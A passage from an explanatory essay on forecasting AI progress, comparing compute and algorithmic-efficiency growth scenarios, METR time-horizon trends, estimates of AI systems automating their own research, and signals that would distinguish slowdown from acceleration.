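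The forecast dates are already outdated. They assume the seven-month doubling time continues, but the best models had already reached time horizons of at least 16 hours by May 2026, and OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. The method is still useful, and so is the finding that a slowdown delays distant milestones most.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives one scenario on each side, with average growth rates for the next decade. Both have training computation growing 2.5-fold a year, well below its recent rate. Algorithmic efficiency grows twofold a year in the moderate scenario and eightfold in the rapid one, where AI systems improve their own algorithms. Multiplying the two growth rates in each scenario and converting at 3.8 ECI points per doubling gives about 9 points a year for the moderate scenario and 17 for the rapid one.

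So even the rapid scenario is, on average, only slightly faster than progress today. Most of the growth in algorithmic efficiency makes up for slower growth in computation. But the paper stresses that much of the growth could come in a short burst, which would feel very different from ten years of steady progress. It estimates a roughly even chance that, once AI can do the research, such a feedback loop would make progress accelerate.

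Genewein and colleagues also estimate that if investment in computing stopped growing, the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year. A fourfold fall means that the amount of AI work a fixed budget can run doubles twice a year, close to the 2.1 doublings in the slowdown table. The researchers leave open whether capability would grow linearly, exponentially or faster, because nobody knows how much new capability each doubling will bring.

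Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study published in August 2025, in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of past predictions, gave 8%. Growth that fast would mean nearly 12 doublings of effective compute and about 45 ECI points a year.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. His forecast does not imply that progress would accelerate. An AI system could replace every researcher at a company without speeding up progress if each discovery were harder than the last or every experiment had to wait for computers.

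The forecasts disagree mainly about whether algorithms can keep improving without much more computing power. Whitfill and colleagues assume this is impossible, but the rapid scenario depends on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes a middle position. It predicts that limits on computing power will slow growth in the time horizon somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. It also predicts substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, a length the best models may already have reached.

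The evidence so far favours the middle position. The feedback from AI-assisted research appears to be real but, on Cunningham and colleagues' generous estimate, only about 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. If spending stopped growing tomorrow, a reasonable forecast would be progress of 3 to 8 ECI points a year, with the upper end more likely at first.

### What to watch

Progress alone can't distinguish these forecasts, because fast progress may simply reflect fast growth in spending. A forecaster needs to follow both.

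| Growth in research spending | Yearly ECI gain | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Falls towards 8 points or fewer | Spending had been covering the rising cost |
| Slows | Stays near 15 points | Better algorithms or AI researchers are replacing computing |
| Continues | Falls well below 15 points | Each gain is becoming expensive faster than before |
| Continues | Rises well above 15 points | Feedback, or a new method |

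A spending slowdown would first appear as smaller orders for chips and data centres, a year or more before it affected models. The largest training runs would then grow less than about twofold a year. To see whether algorithmic progress was slowing too, a forecaster could check how much computation developers needed to match the previous year's best model. Needing a third of the computation originally used would be normal, while needing two-thirds would match the last row of the slowdown table.

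The time horizon would show the change more clearly than the ECI, if METR had tasks long enough to measure it. At the current pace, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. It would grow threefold once spending growth had fully stopped, and 1.8-fold if algorithmic progress slowed as well. Measurement errors are large, but they would not hide the difference between eightfold and 1.8-fold growth for long.

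Acceleration may be harder to predict. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its model, AI research can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, for instance because researchers were very productive to begin with.

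The paper therefore recommends measuring the process directly. A forecaster would want to know how much each new model speeds up research, how much of that improvement carries over into the next model, how long each generation takes to develop, and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Of these, outsiders can most easily see whether the time between generations is shrinking. Watching a single company may not be enough, because improvements that spread between developers can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is self-amplifying by itself.

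The third row of the table, where spending still grows quickly while yearly gains shrink, is the pattern most like Eroom's law. Spending cuts could not explain this pattern, so a forecaster would have to look for a cause within the research. Seeing it would be a good reason to give the drug precedent more weight, especially if it lasted two years or more and appeared in the time horizon as well as the ECI.
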